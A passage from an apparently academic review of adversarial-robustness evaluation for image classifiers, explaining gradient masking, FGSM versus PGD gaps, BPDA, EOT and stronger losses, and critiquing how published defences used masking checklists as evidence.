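Too few steps, badly sized steps and returning the wrong point can all make PGD do worse than FGSM, so the evaluator should correct those settings first. If PGD still fails, the next step is to check whether the gradient correctly predicts changes in the loss. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, the two sides of

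$$v\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should nearly agree. The left side comes from backpropagation, and the right side needs only two evaluations of the loss.

*DRIFT* (2025) used this check on a defence for ImageNet classifiers, with ten random directions per image. The median gradient length was 1.67, the two sides mostly differed by 0.001 to 0.01, and the paper concluded that the gradients were not masked. But a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so for 224-by-224 colour images, which have 150,528 inputs, the left side would typically be only about 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004. If the reported differences are absolute, they are about as large as the quantity being tested. It is better to choose v along the gradient, where the left side equals the gradient's full length, and to report the relative error.

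Another check replaces the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. For one compression model, the attack worked about as well with noise as with the model's gradient, so the gradient gave the attack almost no information.

Passing these checks doesn't rule out a reversed gap. On the one-pixel curve B, the gradient is correct everywhere, but PGD still stops at the small peak.

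### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues use the term shattered gradients for gradients that are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/7 before classification. A pixel at 0.49 becomes 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Small changes to the pixel don't change the rounded value, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel is also zero, however sensitive the classifier is to the rounded value.

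FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and PGD stays wherever it starts. Both attacks fail, so the gap between them is close to zero. But raising the pixel by 8/255, to 0.52, makes it round to 4/7, which raises the network's input by 0.14. The defence makes the perturbation more than four times larger, but also keeps both attacks from finding it.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, replaces the missing derivative. Let g be the preprocessing step and f the classifier. If g(x) is close to x, the derivative of g is roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. The attack can therefore use

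$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

At each step of PGD, the evaluator:

1. runs the current image $\hat x$ through the real preprocessing step g;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's input, $g(\hat x)$;
3. uses that gradient to update $\hat x$, as if g had not been there.

More generally, the evaluator can replace any layer with a similar smooth function in the backward pass only. When Athalye and colleagues also used the replacement in the forward pass, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

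For example, *Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues, replaces each pixel value x with l zeros and ones, where entry k is 1 if x > k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper also introduces an iterated attack for these encoded inputs and uses it in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network trained this way was 80% accurate under that attack.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function

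$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

Rounding this up gives the encoding. (The paper prints rounding down, which would make almost every entry zero.) The unrounded version has slope 1 for entries that are on and 0 for the rest, so the gradient for a pixel at 0.66 is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six entries. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%.

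The published evaluation already contained a sign of gradient masking, because an attack without access to the encoded network's gradient did better than the attack designed for that network. The more successful attack used adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network and lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%.

A shattered gradient that is wrong rather than zero can produce a reversed gap, as in SABRE. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, even in a useless direction, while PGD with small steps may reverse direction repeatedly and stay closer to the original image. FGSM can then fool more images just by making a larger change.

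### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so each run gives a different gradient. An attack that uses the gradient from a single run may target a version of the classifier that never appears again.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, aims at the average loss instead. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

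$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

At every step, the attack draws k new transformations, computes a gradient through each, averages the gradients and moves in the direction of the average's sign.

Randomness alone needn't cause a reversed gap. If a single random gradient of a two-class linear classifier gives the right direction for a pixel 60% of the time, FGSM moves that pixel by an average of 0.2ε in the right direction. With 100 steps of ε/4, PGD moves it by about 0.56ε on average, because errors at different steps partly cancel. With only four such steps, PGD averages 0.2ε, the same as FGSM.

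The number of samples matters more. If the noise is normally distributed, averaging ten gradients raises FGSM's expected movement to about 0.58ε, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.99ε. A one-step attack with 100 samples will therefore beat a short iterated attack with ten samples per step, even on a loss with no misleading peaks.

This probably explains part of a reversed gap in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). The defence randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, keeping large values more often, and scales up the rest. The paper reports an iterated attack as well as single-step ones, although Athalye and colleagues write that its evaluation used only single-step attacks. The table compares the pruned network's CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent. The one-step column shows the unpruned network's accuracy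 plus the gains the paper reports.

| Budget (brightness levels) | One step, 100 samples | Iterated, 10 samples per step | Iterated, computed on the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 72.7 | 80.2 | 67.0 |

The iterated attack moved one brightness level per step and took one step for each level in the budget. With a budget of one level, it was the same as FGSM except that it used fewer samples, so it can't have got stuck. The 3.5-point reversed gap must come from the smaller sample or from chance. At two levels, the gap is −7.5 points. The transfer attack in the last column is a clearer warning because it did better than both attacks that used the pruned network's own gradient.

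Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported that accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. But according to *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), a flaw in their version of the defence weakened it, and the attack is not effective against the correct version. The defence is still broken, because a new use of BPDA lowered accuracy to 0.1%, but averaging gradients was not enough. An evaluator who reimplements a defence should first reproduce its published accuracy under the original attack.

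EOT did work against random resizing and padding. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299-by-299 ImageNet photograph to a random size below 331 and placed it at random in a 331-by-331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. They considered an attack on all of them "computationally impossible" and attacked a small fixed set instead. Their strongest attack left an Inception v3 network with 32.8% accuracy.

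An attack can sample the patterns instead of covering them all, because the error in an average of k random gradients shrinks in proportion to 1/√k however many patterns there are. EOT also draws new patterns at each step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a few of them. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at ε = 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

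Xie and colleagues' other results are not a valid comparison of one-step and iterated attacks, although they appear to show a large reversed gap. The defended Inception v3 was 52.4% accurate under FGSM with a budget of ten brightness levels, and 98.3% accurate under DeepFool, an iterated attack. However, the researchers computed both attacks on the undefended network, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that crosses the decision boundary. A slight resizing easily undoes a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary. FGSM uses its whole budget, so more of its effect survives.

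### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences clean each input with a long computation before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so over 100 steps, a derivative of 0.9 at each step shrinks the gradient by a factor of almost 40,000, and a derivative of 1.1 increases it by a factor of almost 14,000.

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a uniform change in its size does not affect them unless the gradient shrinks enough to round to zero, in which case both attacks stop moving. If the steps shrink some directions and stretch others, the few stretched directions dominate the gradient, and it becomes a poor guide to the rest. The gap between the two attacks is near zero when the gradient rounds to zero, but it can have either sign when a few directions dominate.

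Reparameterisation avoids the long computation. Let g be the cleaning step. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces only images that g leaves alone:

$$x=h(z),\qquad g(h(z))=h(z)\ \text{ for all } z,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z)).$$

The attack then searches over z, and each gradient passes through h once instead of through every step of g. The attack must separately keep the image h(z) close to the original.

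Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network G can produce. G can itself serve as h. They started from the z that best reproduced the original image x and then minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where ℓ is low when the classifier mislabels the image and c sets the balance between the two aims. The search took 50,000 steps and under a minute per image. It found an adversarial example every time, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

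These examples would defeat a defence that found the closest image perfectly. The real Defense-GAN uses an imperfect search, which moved the adversarial images slightly and made them harmless. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defence with BPDA, and accuracy fell only to 55%. Because this result comes from one attack, it is an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack. An accident of the search procedure seems a weak reason to expect the defence to hold against better attacks.

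BPDA was more effective against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and considered an attack through the whole defence impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. BPDA skipped the long computation in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%.

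BPDA with the identity function makes sense only if the cleaning step changes the image little, and reparameterisation needs a suitable function h, which may be hard to find. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes a defence that runs its own attack on every input before classification. BPDA with the identity function, averaged over 500 samples, found adversarial examples only when the defence's internal attack took too few steps. This result may mean that the defence is strong, or that the identity function is a poor substitute for a transformation that alters the image on purpose. The paper also calls the reparameterisation function extremely hard to derive directly.

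Newer defences that add noise to an image and then remove it over many steps with a diffusion model present the same difficulty. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that some evaluations of these defences computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, and that the tool DiffBreak now computes them correctly. The review finds no single procedure that handles deterministic defences, random defences, and systems that combine several kinds of input or act as agents.

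### Losses that round to zero

An ordinary network with no preprocessing and no randomness can also have a zero gradient if it is very confident. Let $s_i$ be the raw score for class i and $p_i$ its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x s_i\;-\;(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y .$$

If the true class y has a probability near 1, every coefficient in the loss gradient is near zero. Exact arithmetic would still give the right signs, but computers usually store these numbers in single precision. With two classes, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the true class's score exceeds the other's by about 17. The true class's term then disappears while the other class's term remains, so the gradient points in the wrong direction. When the difference reaches roughly 90 to 100, the other class's probability also rounds to zero and the gradient vanishes.

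Dividing all the scores by a constant α > 1 fixes this without changing any prediction, because the highest score stays highest. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes how multiplying the scores by a large enough number stops PGD completely while leaving every adversarial example in place.

The constant α should not be too large. Suppose the true class scores 200 and two wrong classes score 90 and 10. With α = 10, the gradient gives the class at 90 almost 3,000 times the weight of the class at 10, so the attack targets the class that is closer to overtaking the true one. With α = 1,000, the gradient weights the two wrong classes almost equally. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derives a scaling factor that minimises the rounding error. In Yu's experiments on three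 image datasets, the resulting loss gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy and several alternatives.

The evaluator can also change the loss. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}s_i-s_y}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above it equals −110/190 ≈ −0.58, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it. The numerator alone is an older loss from Carlini and Wagner. It avoids the rounding problem at ordinary scales, but across 43 networks it left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR and was never more than 5 points better.

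The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the same study had 78.9% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 44.5% with DLR. Another had 85.6% with cross-entropy and 0.5% with DLR. On the first network, ordinary PGD also gave 78.9% with each of three very different step sizes, as expected if the attack barely moves. FGSM with cross-entropy would have failed on almost the same images, so the gap between the one-step and iterated attacks would have been small.

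Standard DLR loss needs at least three classes. The ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* have two, so the researchers repaired the attack with a modified DLR loss. Besides the reversed gap on a ResNet-20, *Busting the Paper Ballot* also reports that raising the budget did not steadily strengthen Auto-PGD against another network.

### Correct gradients that lead to small peaks

If the gradient is correct and the attack still stalls, the loss may have many small peaks, as on curve B. Running PGD with steps of 2ε is a useful test. From anywhere in the box, such a step moves every pixel with a nonzero slope to the edge, and the first step from the original image produces the FGSM image. PGD with these steps is therefore a series of one-step attacks and can jump over small peaks.

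*Reliable evaluation* compared step sizes for PGD, using 100 steps and five starts. On Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, steps of 2ε were slightly less effective than steps of ε/4, leaving accuracy at 46.5% rather than 44.8%. On a network that Zhang and Wang published in 2019, the larger steps were much more effective, leaving accuracy at 57.3% rather than 66.8%. AutoAttack lowered that network's accuracy to 36.6%, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples at every step size. The paper suggests that large steps turn PGD into an "informed random search", which works better when the loss is unsuitable for following gradients.

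EOT doesn't help here. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that EOT improves the estimate of the gradient at x but gives no information about the gradient at x + δ. It proposes smoothing the loss over nearby points. On curve B, PGD turns back at 0.12 because the slope there is −1. The average slope over all points within 0.1 of 0.12 is about +0.5, so an attack that used the average from there on would continue past the dip and reach the error. Smoothing over too wide a region would also hide narrow adversarial regions, so the evaluator should try several widths.

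### Which signs revealed the 2018 failures

The defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked show how often the one-step comparison would have helped. The accuracies are percentages, and the datasets and budgets differ between rows. Input transformations include compression, reduced colour depth and rebuilding an image from patches of clean images.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After repair | Repair | Warning sign |
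|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | BPDA | Transfer attack was stronger |
| Input transformations | Over 60 | 0 | BPDA, EOT or both | Steps with no derivative |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 76.7 | 0.1 | BPDA (2020) | Transfer attack was stronger; reversed gap |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 | EOT | Attack used only a few fixed patterns |
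| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 | BPDA | No attack through the whole defence |
| Defense-GAN | Over 95 | 55 | BPDA | Unlimited budget still failed |

Only activation pruning had a reversed gap in its published results, and unequal sampling may account for much of it. Defense-GAN's evaluation had a more obvious warning sign, because its attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of images against the strongest version even though it allowed perturbations of any size.

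An unlimited attack also failed completely against a seventh method, a detector that measures distances from an input to its nearest neighbours. The distances have derivatives, but changing the image can change which neighbours are nearest, and the gradient doesn't account for that. Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the loss and searched for images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

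## Weak classifiers that pass the comparison

A classifier passes the comparison if PGD fools it on more images than FGSM does. Developers of defences often cite a pass as evidence that their classifier does not mask its gradients. But a weak classifier can pass, because PGD can find a few more adversarial examples than FGSM while both attacks miss most of them.

### Faults that both attacks share

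FGSM and PGD backpropagate through the same network, normally with the same loss. If PGD starts at the original image, its first gradient is the one FGSM uses. A loss that rounds to zero, or a preprocessing step with no useful derivative, therefore harms both attacks. Starting PGD at a random point doesn't repair the loss or the gradient.

The gap cannot reveal the images that both attacks miss. Let R be the share of test images on which the classifier is truly robust, and B the share that have adversarial examples which neither attack finds. Let P be the share that only PGD fools and F the share that only FGSM fools. Then

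$$A_{\text{FGSM}}=R+B+P,\qquad A_{\text{PGD}}=R+B+F,\qquad \text{gap}=P-F.$$

B raises both accuracies equally, so it cancels in the gap. A classifier with R = 60% and B = 0 has the same accuracies and gap as one with R = 0 and B = 60%. Images whose loss resembles curve C in the one-pixel example count toward B when PGD starts at the original image.

A stronger attack can show that B is large. The classifier's accuracy under that attack is at least R, so it can be at most B + F lower than its accuracy under PGD. If AutoAttack lowers accuracy 30 points below PGD's, and FGSM fools hardly any images that PGD misses, then B is at least about 30%.

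In practice, almost every network passes the comparison. Gomes attacked 25 networks at 8/255, and none had a reversed gap. He judged six of them to be masking their gradients, including the two networks with the largest gaps, both trained on FGSM examples.

The meaning of a pass also depends on how well PGD was run. A poor PGD attack can easily beat FGSM when FGSM is failing. This happened with Zhao and colleagues' network trained with stored starts, which had collapsed completely but kept some accuracy under ten-step PGD. An evaluator can correct this error by adding steps and restarts until the accuracy levels off. If it has already levelled off, the evaluator needs a different loss or a different kind of attack.

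### Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation

Feature Scattering (2019) and Adversarial Interpolation (2020) are the two published defences in Gomes's study that had ordinary gaps but did much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. Feature Scattering trains on images that are perturbed, without using their labels, so that their internal features move away from those of the clean images. Adversarial Interpolation perturbs each training image towards the features of another image and also adjusts its label.

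The table gives Gomes's accuracies for both, in percent. For comparison, it includes a defence trained with extra unlabelled images, which showed no sign of masking, and his PGD-trained ResNet-18.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
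| Extra unlabelled images | 88.0 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 33.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 8.0 |

Both defences have smaller gaps at 8/255 than the PGD-trained network. They had the two highest PGD accuracies of the 11 published defences that Gomes tested, but tied for ninth under AutoAttack.

A longer PGD attack would not have corrected the ranking. In *Reliable evaluation*, Zhang and Wang's defence, Feature Scattering, kept 66.8% accuracy under 100 steps of ε/4, close to the 67.5% that Gomes measured with 25 steps. The attack had converged, but the measured accuracy was still too high.

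Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers Feature Scattering's PGD accuracy by only 6 points and Adversarial Interpolation's by 3.5, while the other nine published defences lose between 26 and 34. Any adversarial example within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so the 39% upper bound on both defences' robust accuracy at the smaller budget also holds at the larger one. PGD at 16/255 therefore overstated their accuracy by at least 22.5 and 31 points respectively.

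The same warning sign appears with FGSM alone. Doubling the budget lowers FGSM accuracy by 0.5 points for Feature Scattering and 1.5 for Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 16 to 25 points for the other nine. This test reuses the gradient FGSM has already computed, so it needs only one more prediction per image. It works only if accuracy is high enough to begin with. Gomes's undefended ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs also lost just half a point, because it already misclassified almost every FGSM image at the smaller budget.

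Gomes also ran PGD with no limit on the perturbation, which should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy and Feature Scattering fell to 0%, so this check gave a weak warning for one defence and none for the other. The overestimate was just as large on training images, where Adversarial Interpolation labelled 100% correctly under FGSM and 99% under PGD, but 60.5% under AutoAttack.

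An AutoAttack accuracy of 39% still means that these networks have some robustness, since AutoAttack reduced all three undefended networks to zero. A stronger attack might lower the 39% further. On present evidence, the two defences made the networks harder to fool, but by much less than the PGD results suggested.

### A defence that listed the checks as passed

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to cluster each class's internal features around a learned centre, far from the centres of other classes. They argued that an attacker with a small perturbation budget could not then move an image from one class's region to another's. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, are for a budget of 0.03.

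| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Separated features | 90.5 | 67.7 | 27.2 | 40.5 |
| Separated features and FGSM examples | 91.3 | 75.8 | 42.5 | 33.3 |
| Separated features and PGD examples | 91.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 | 28.2 |

The paper concludes that the defence doesn't mask gradients, because iterated attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. But when *Reliable evaluation* ran AutoAttack on a network that Mustafa and colleagues had released, the network's accuracy fell below 1%. The same method produced this network, though it may not be in the table.

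The published PGD attack was weak. It took ten steps of ε/10 from a random start, so a pixel that began on the wrong side of its original value could not reach the opposite edge of the box. If the gradient never changes sign, the average pixel ends 0.75ε from its original value in the right direction, while FGSM moves it by the full ε. This PGD attack still beat FGSM by 28 points on the defended network because FGSM did so badly there. The gap therefore gives little reassurance about the defense.

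On the paper's own figures, comparing the gap with a reference model's would not have helped. At a budget of 0.02, the paper reports a gap of 23.1 points for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method and 20.0 points for the best version of the new defence. The two networks differ more clearly in how much FGSM accuracy falls when the budget rises from 0.02 to 0.04. It drops from 71.6% to 47.4% for the reference network, but only from 78.5% to 69.9% for the defended one.

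The black-box check was also easy to pass, because even a weak white-box attack can beat a weak black-box attack. Mustafa and colleagues computed their transfer attacks on an undefended VGG-19 network, and the defended network kept 88.8% accuracy. Examples computed on an adversarially trained network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 71.7%.

### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, adds a penalty to adversarial training. If s(x) is the list of raw scores (logits) for an image and x′ is the adversarial example that the training attack found, the penalty is

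$$\lambda\,\|s(x)-s(x')\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty is small if the network really gives nearby images similar scores, or if the training attack stalls at a point where the scores are similar. Optimisation can reach either solution, as with the degenerate minimum in FGSM training, although here the training attack takes many steps.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial logit pairing under PGD at 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a longer attack and measured 0.6%. Logit squeezing, a related method, failed in much the same way when Mosbach and colleagues used larger steps and thousands of random starts.

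### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also fail with a correct gradient if the loss combines two aims and one of them dominates. To cause an error, the attacker must raise the score $s_j$ of some wrong class above the true class's score $s_y$. The gradient of the difference is

$$\nabla_x(s_j-s_y)=\nabla_x s_j-\nabla_x s_y .$$

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Jiang et al., 2023) describes defences in which one term of the margin loss has a much larger gradient than the other near the image, so the attack follows that gradient even when it doesn't help find an adversarial example. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the margin loss gradient, so both FGSM and PGD are affected.

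For example, suppose an image has one pixel, which can change by up to 1 in either direction, and the true class's score starts 1 above the wrong class's. Raising the pixel lowers the true class's score at a rate of 5, but only for changes between −0.1 and +0.1. Outside that range, the true class's score is flat. Lowering the pixel raises the wrong class's score at a rate of 2 over the whole allowed range. At the original value, raising the pixel therefore helps the attack at a rate of 5 and hurts it at a rate of 2, so the attack raises the pixel.

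| Change in the pixel | Effect through the true class | Effect through the wrong class | Wrong class's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| +0.1 (where PGD stops) | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| +1 (FGSM) | +0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The classifier errs only at changes below −0.75, and both attacks move in the opposite direction. An attack that first raises the wrong class's score alone would move straight to −1. Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack works this way: it follows one term of the score difference in its first stage and the full difference in its second. On 11 of the 24 defences they tested, it lowered accuracy by over a percentage point more than the best single attack they compared it with.

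They also link the problem to label smoothing, which trains a network to give the wrong classes some probability. Feature Scattering uses smoothed labels, so imbalanced gradients may be one reason PGD does so badly against it. In this example 45% of random starts would succeed, but random starts are less dependable in higher dimensions.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019, also pairs the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Its loss for one image is

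$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The number β sets the weight of the second term. Because of the resemblance to logit pairing, Li and colleagues tested whether TRADES can produce the same fault.

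The table compares a normal and an unstable training run of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with accuracies in percent. Both runs used a ten-step training attack at 8/255 and differed only in the random seed. Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses only the classifier's outputs.

| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Auto-PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
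|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable network has higher accuracy on both clean images and ten-step PGD, so a developer who trained several networks and kept the best would choose it. Both kinds of error contribute to the overestimate of its robustness. A better-run gradient attack lowers its accuracy by 9.5 points, so ten-step PGD had not converged. Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, lowers it by another 7 points.

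The difference can be even larger. With a falling learning rate, networks trained with β = 1 averaged 28.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and those trained with β = 6 averaged 29.4%. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 4.8% and 24.4%.

How often this happens depends on the training settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, these were the counts out of ten runs:

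| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, only one run in six was unstable at β = 1, and none was at β = 3 or 6. TRADES is therefore not generally unstable, but a single run with a low β needs a stronger evaluation than PGD.

FOSC uses the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise, and it reveals the change during training. In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under ten-step PGD changed little. The average cosine between the gradient signs at different attack steps also changed sharply in that epoch, so PGD was no longer moving steadily in one direction.

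Another symptom was that the gap between training accuracy on clean and attacked images suddenly shrank, and in some epochs the network did better on the attacked images. Kurakin and colleagues first saw this effect with FGSM, but here multi-step training produced it. Li and colleagues blame the KL term, whose gradient with respect to the weights spiked at epoch 102 while the cross-entropy term's gradient stayed steady. Their explanation seems incomplete, because lowering β gives the KL term less weight but makes unstable runs more common.

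Some networks recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call "self-healing". In one run, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142 and FOSC fell almost to zero. They suggest that a difficult batch caused a large update, which moved the weights out of the region where the loss was distorted. Even if the final network is sound, developers who keep the weights with the highest PGD accuracy could select an earlier, unsound version.

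Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. When FOSC passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches and excluded that epoch's weights from selection. With the same seeds, the average difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 points in normal runs.

### Checklists as evidence in papers

Athalye and colleagues published their warning signs to help evaluators find masking, and many papers have since used their absence as evidence that a defence is sound. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) add a second network that estimates how an attack has changed the predicted label and corrects the label. They checked for all five signs and found none. In one test, they sampled 100,000 random points around images that had withstood PGD and found no adversarial examples.

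The paper's comparison gave 76.8% accuracy under one-step PGD and 44.8% under 40 steps. Its step size for PGD is 0.007, less than a quarter of the 8/255 budget. If the one-step attack used that step size too, most classifiers would have shown a large gap. The defended network's 2.5-point improvement over ordinary adversarial training under PGD shrank to 0.4 points under AutoAttack (39.4% against 39.0%), which is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5 points.

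Two other attacks in the same paper gave conflicting results, which none of the five checks covers. Both limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, and both reduced the accuracy of a model with ordinary adversarial training to about zero. Against the new defence, accuracy was 43.2% under one attack and 10.6% under the other, so the first attack was clearly missing many adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues reported these results as an improvement in robustness.

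Papers still use the checks this way. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defends spiking neural networks, whose units output 1 when an internal value exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This step has no useful derivative, so both training and attacks replace it with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA. The usual approximation has a nonzero slope only near the threshold, and the paper's method trains the network to keep fewer internal values there. The method could therefore raise accuracy under attack simply by shrinking the gradient attacks use.

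The paper marks all five checks "Pass". An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 59.3% accuracy under FGSM and 33.4% under seven-step PGD. But both attacks relied on an approximate gradient. For another of the networks, accuracy under PGD was 58.7% with one approximation and 22.8% with another, and a third might lower it further.

Jiang and colleagues considered the random-sampling check passed based on an argument that sampling could matter only if gradient attacks failed to provide adversarial examples. But a gradient attack can succeed on many images and miss others, and the check is meant for the ones it misses. Their only gradient-free test used random noise, which doesn't search for the most damaging change.

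Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report a fuller evaluation. Their module, A3, rescales a network's internal values. To rule out obfuscated gradients, they show that accuracy falls as attacks use more steps and larger budgets, and that white-box attacks lower accuracy more than the black-box Square Attack does. They also report accuracy under AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at an attack budget of 8/255.

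| Network | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 57.0 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 48.2 | 44.3 |
| With A3 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 52.3 | 47.3 |
| Improvement | 5.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under 20-step PGD is 3.8 points with A3 and 7.8 without it, so A3 looks better by that measure. But PGD overstates the network's accuracy by far more with A3, since AutoAttack lowers it by another 11.4 points, compared with 4.8 without A3.

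Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the improvement is real because it changes little as the number of PGD steps grows. But an unsuitable loss would produce the same pattern, because every extra step follows that loss. Switching to Carlini and Wagner's loss removes more than half of the improvement with only 30 steps. A3 does seem to make the network more robust, but the AutoAttack figures support an improvement of 3 points, not 9.5.

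### Why the checks are still worth running

The checks need far less computation than AutoAttack, and they can reveal mistakes before anyone spends time on a larger evaluation. FGSM needs one gradient per image, and the evaluator will run PGD anyway. SABRE's reversed gap was visible in its published results, and Carlini found a single faulty line of code by following it up.

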